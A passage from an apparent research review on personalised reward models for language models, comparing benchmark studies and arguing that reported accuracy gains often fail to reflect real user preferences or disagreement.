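log π(token | text so far) + λ · r(text so far with the token added),

where λ sets the influence of the reward. This avoids training a separate policy for each user, but it requires scores for unfinished text, whereas people normally compare complete responses.

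The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between the generated title and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, features and weights trained together | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, features and weights trained in turn | 85.0% | 41.1 |
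| User's past examples in the prompt, chosen at random | – | 47.4 |
| User's past examples in the prompt, chosen for relevance | – | 48.9 |

The second and third rows differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, with no difference in the titles, and the fourth row has high accuracy but the worst titles. Across all the reward models, accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 at every model size. Adding examples to the prompt worked best for models with at least 3 billion parameters, but it lowered ROUGE-1 for the smallest model.

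When the shared reward model guided title generation, it scored the guided title above the unguided one in 99.9% of cases, but overlap with the real titles rose by only half a point. Relying on the model's own scores would have hidden how small that gain was.

However, the test is a weaker measure of personal taste than its design suggests. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often pick the correct title by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author. Very different reward models also gave nearly identical results, which may mean that the reward hardly influenced the choice of words. A method that uses finished responses could give different results.

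Ma and colleagues' small ranking network picked better finished responses than general reward models did. When it steered the writing of a single response, the result was usually better than one random candidate but worse than the best of four. A ranker can therefore be useful for selection even if it is poor at steering. These results aren't evidence for personalisation, though, because ranking with somebody else's profile gave almost the same scores. Rezk and colleagues consider generating many candidates for every request too slow.

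*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test whose scores are meant to predict how useful a reward model is. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the responses covered the points, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those written to cover them and about 1.5 to those written to avoid them.

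The best reward model chose the right response 75.9% of the time, and those fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%. The main test withholds the user's history, so these figures measure how often a generally good answer happens to cover what the user wanted, rather than how well the models use information about a person. The rejected responses were also somewhat less helpful, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones, a difference that a model can use without any history. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy. Training a second model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes reversed that loss and often raised accuracy above the level without any history.

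To check the benchmark against practical use, the researchers used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small policy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but neither was statistically significant, which would require a correlation of about 0.89 with only six models. The benchmark's value for choosing a reward model therefore remains unproven.

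Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked people to judge personalised responses. Five language models answered prompts with and without facts about a real user that annotators had judged relevant. In 54.6% of cases, the annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Several also rated answers higher for openly mentioning a fact about the user, but this made almost no difference to the human ratings.

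Reward models trained on the human ratings reached a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, similar to the agreement between individual annotators (0.325). A model could in principle exceed that agreement, because averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise. By the standard reliability formulas, a perfect model of their shared opinion would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average.

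The annotators were also judging for strangers. A user with unusual tastes might love an answer that all three annotators found intrusive, so the study measures whether outsiders approve of the personalisation. PRISM-X is better evidence about users because its respondents were the people whose preferences the model had learned.

### Do gains appear where people disagree?

Supporters of personalisation can respond to these disappointing results by arguing that personal weights can't improve the prediction if everyone prefers the same response, and that no method can learn disagreements the data don't cover. Kang, who cites the findings of Rezk and colleagues as part of a mixed record, similarly says that success depends on how diverse users' tastes are.

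Kang's simulations agree with the theory. In the main experiment, ten simulated users made 400,000 comparisons in total, an average of 40,000 each, and the system's mistakes became rare after an early learning period. Real users supply far fewer labels than that. Every simulated population satisfied the diversity condition, so the experiments don't show what happens when it fails.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the reply more directly in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They compared eight methods on three datasets and measured disagreement separately from the methods' accuracy. The last column shows how often a majority vote matched each user's own choices.

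| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Match with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

The results broadly fit the reply. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose creators built in opposite preferences. On the Reddit data, almost all methods performed about equally well. Dong and colleagues describe the possible gain as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. They doubt that this consistency exceeds 90%. If they are right, and a shared model could match the majority vote, personalisation could add at most three to nine percentage points of accuracy on Reddit.

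Personalisation may have more room to improve predictions than this comparison suggests, because each user's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five users judged every pair at random, each would still match the majority 69% of the time. The comparison also covers only three datasets, and the two with large gains have simulated users who never contradict themselves. Even there, disagreement between users wasn't enough to ensure a gain, since two of the eight methods failed to learn the opposing tastes in P-SOUPS however much data they had.

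Averages can also hide a large benefit to a few people. In a group of eight, a gain of 40 points for one person raises the average by five. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, so a shared reward tended to predict the opposite of that user's choices. Training a separate reward model for each user fixed this, while a personalised model with shared parameters only partly fixed it.

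Fine-tuning an existing reward model on individual users reduced its accuracy on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20% when the users came from P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the datasets with the most room for personalisation. Accuracy barely changed when they came from the Reddit dataset.

PRISM-X doesn't settle how well personalised reward models predict real people's choices. Its participants came from many countries and chose their own topics, so they probably disagreed about a lot. But most supplied few labels, and no two judged the same responses, so supporters of personalised models can reasonably argue that the data didn't cover those disagreements.

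Eldagla and colleagues' result on Community Alignment is harder to explain that way, because personal weights added almost nothing even though each rater supplied plenty of labels. Their frozen features may be the reason, but if researchers can always blame the data or the features, their explanation can't be refuted unless they first measure how much raters disagree. They can measure this on the Community Alignment prompts that many raters labelled. Comparing those labels shows, before anyone fits a personal model, how accurate a single prediction for all raters could be.
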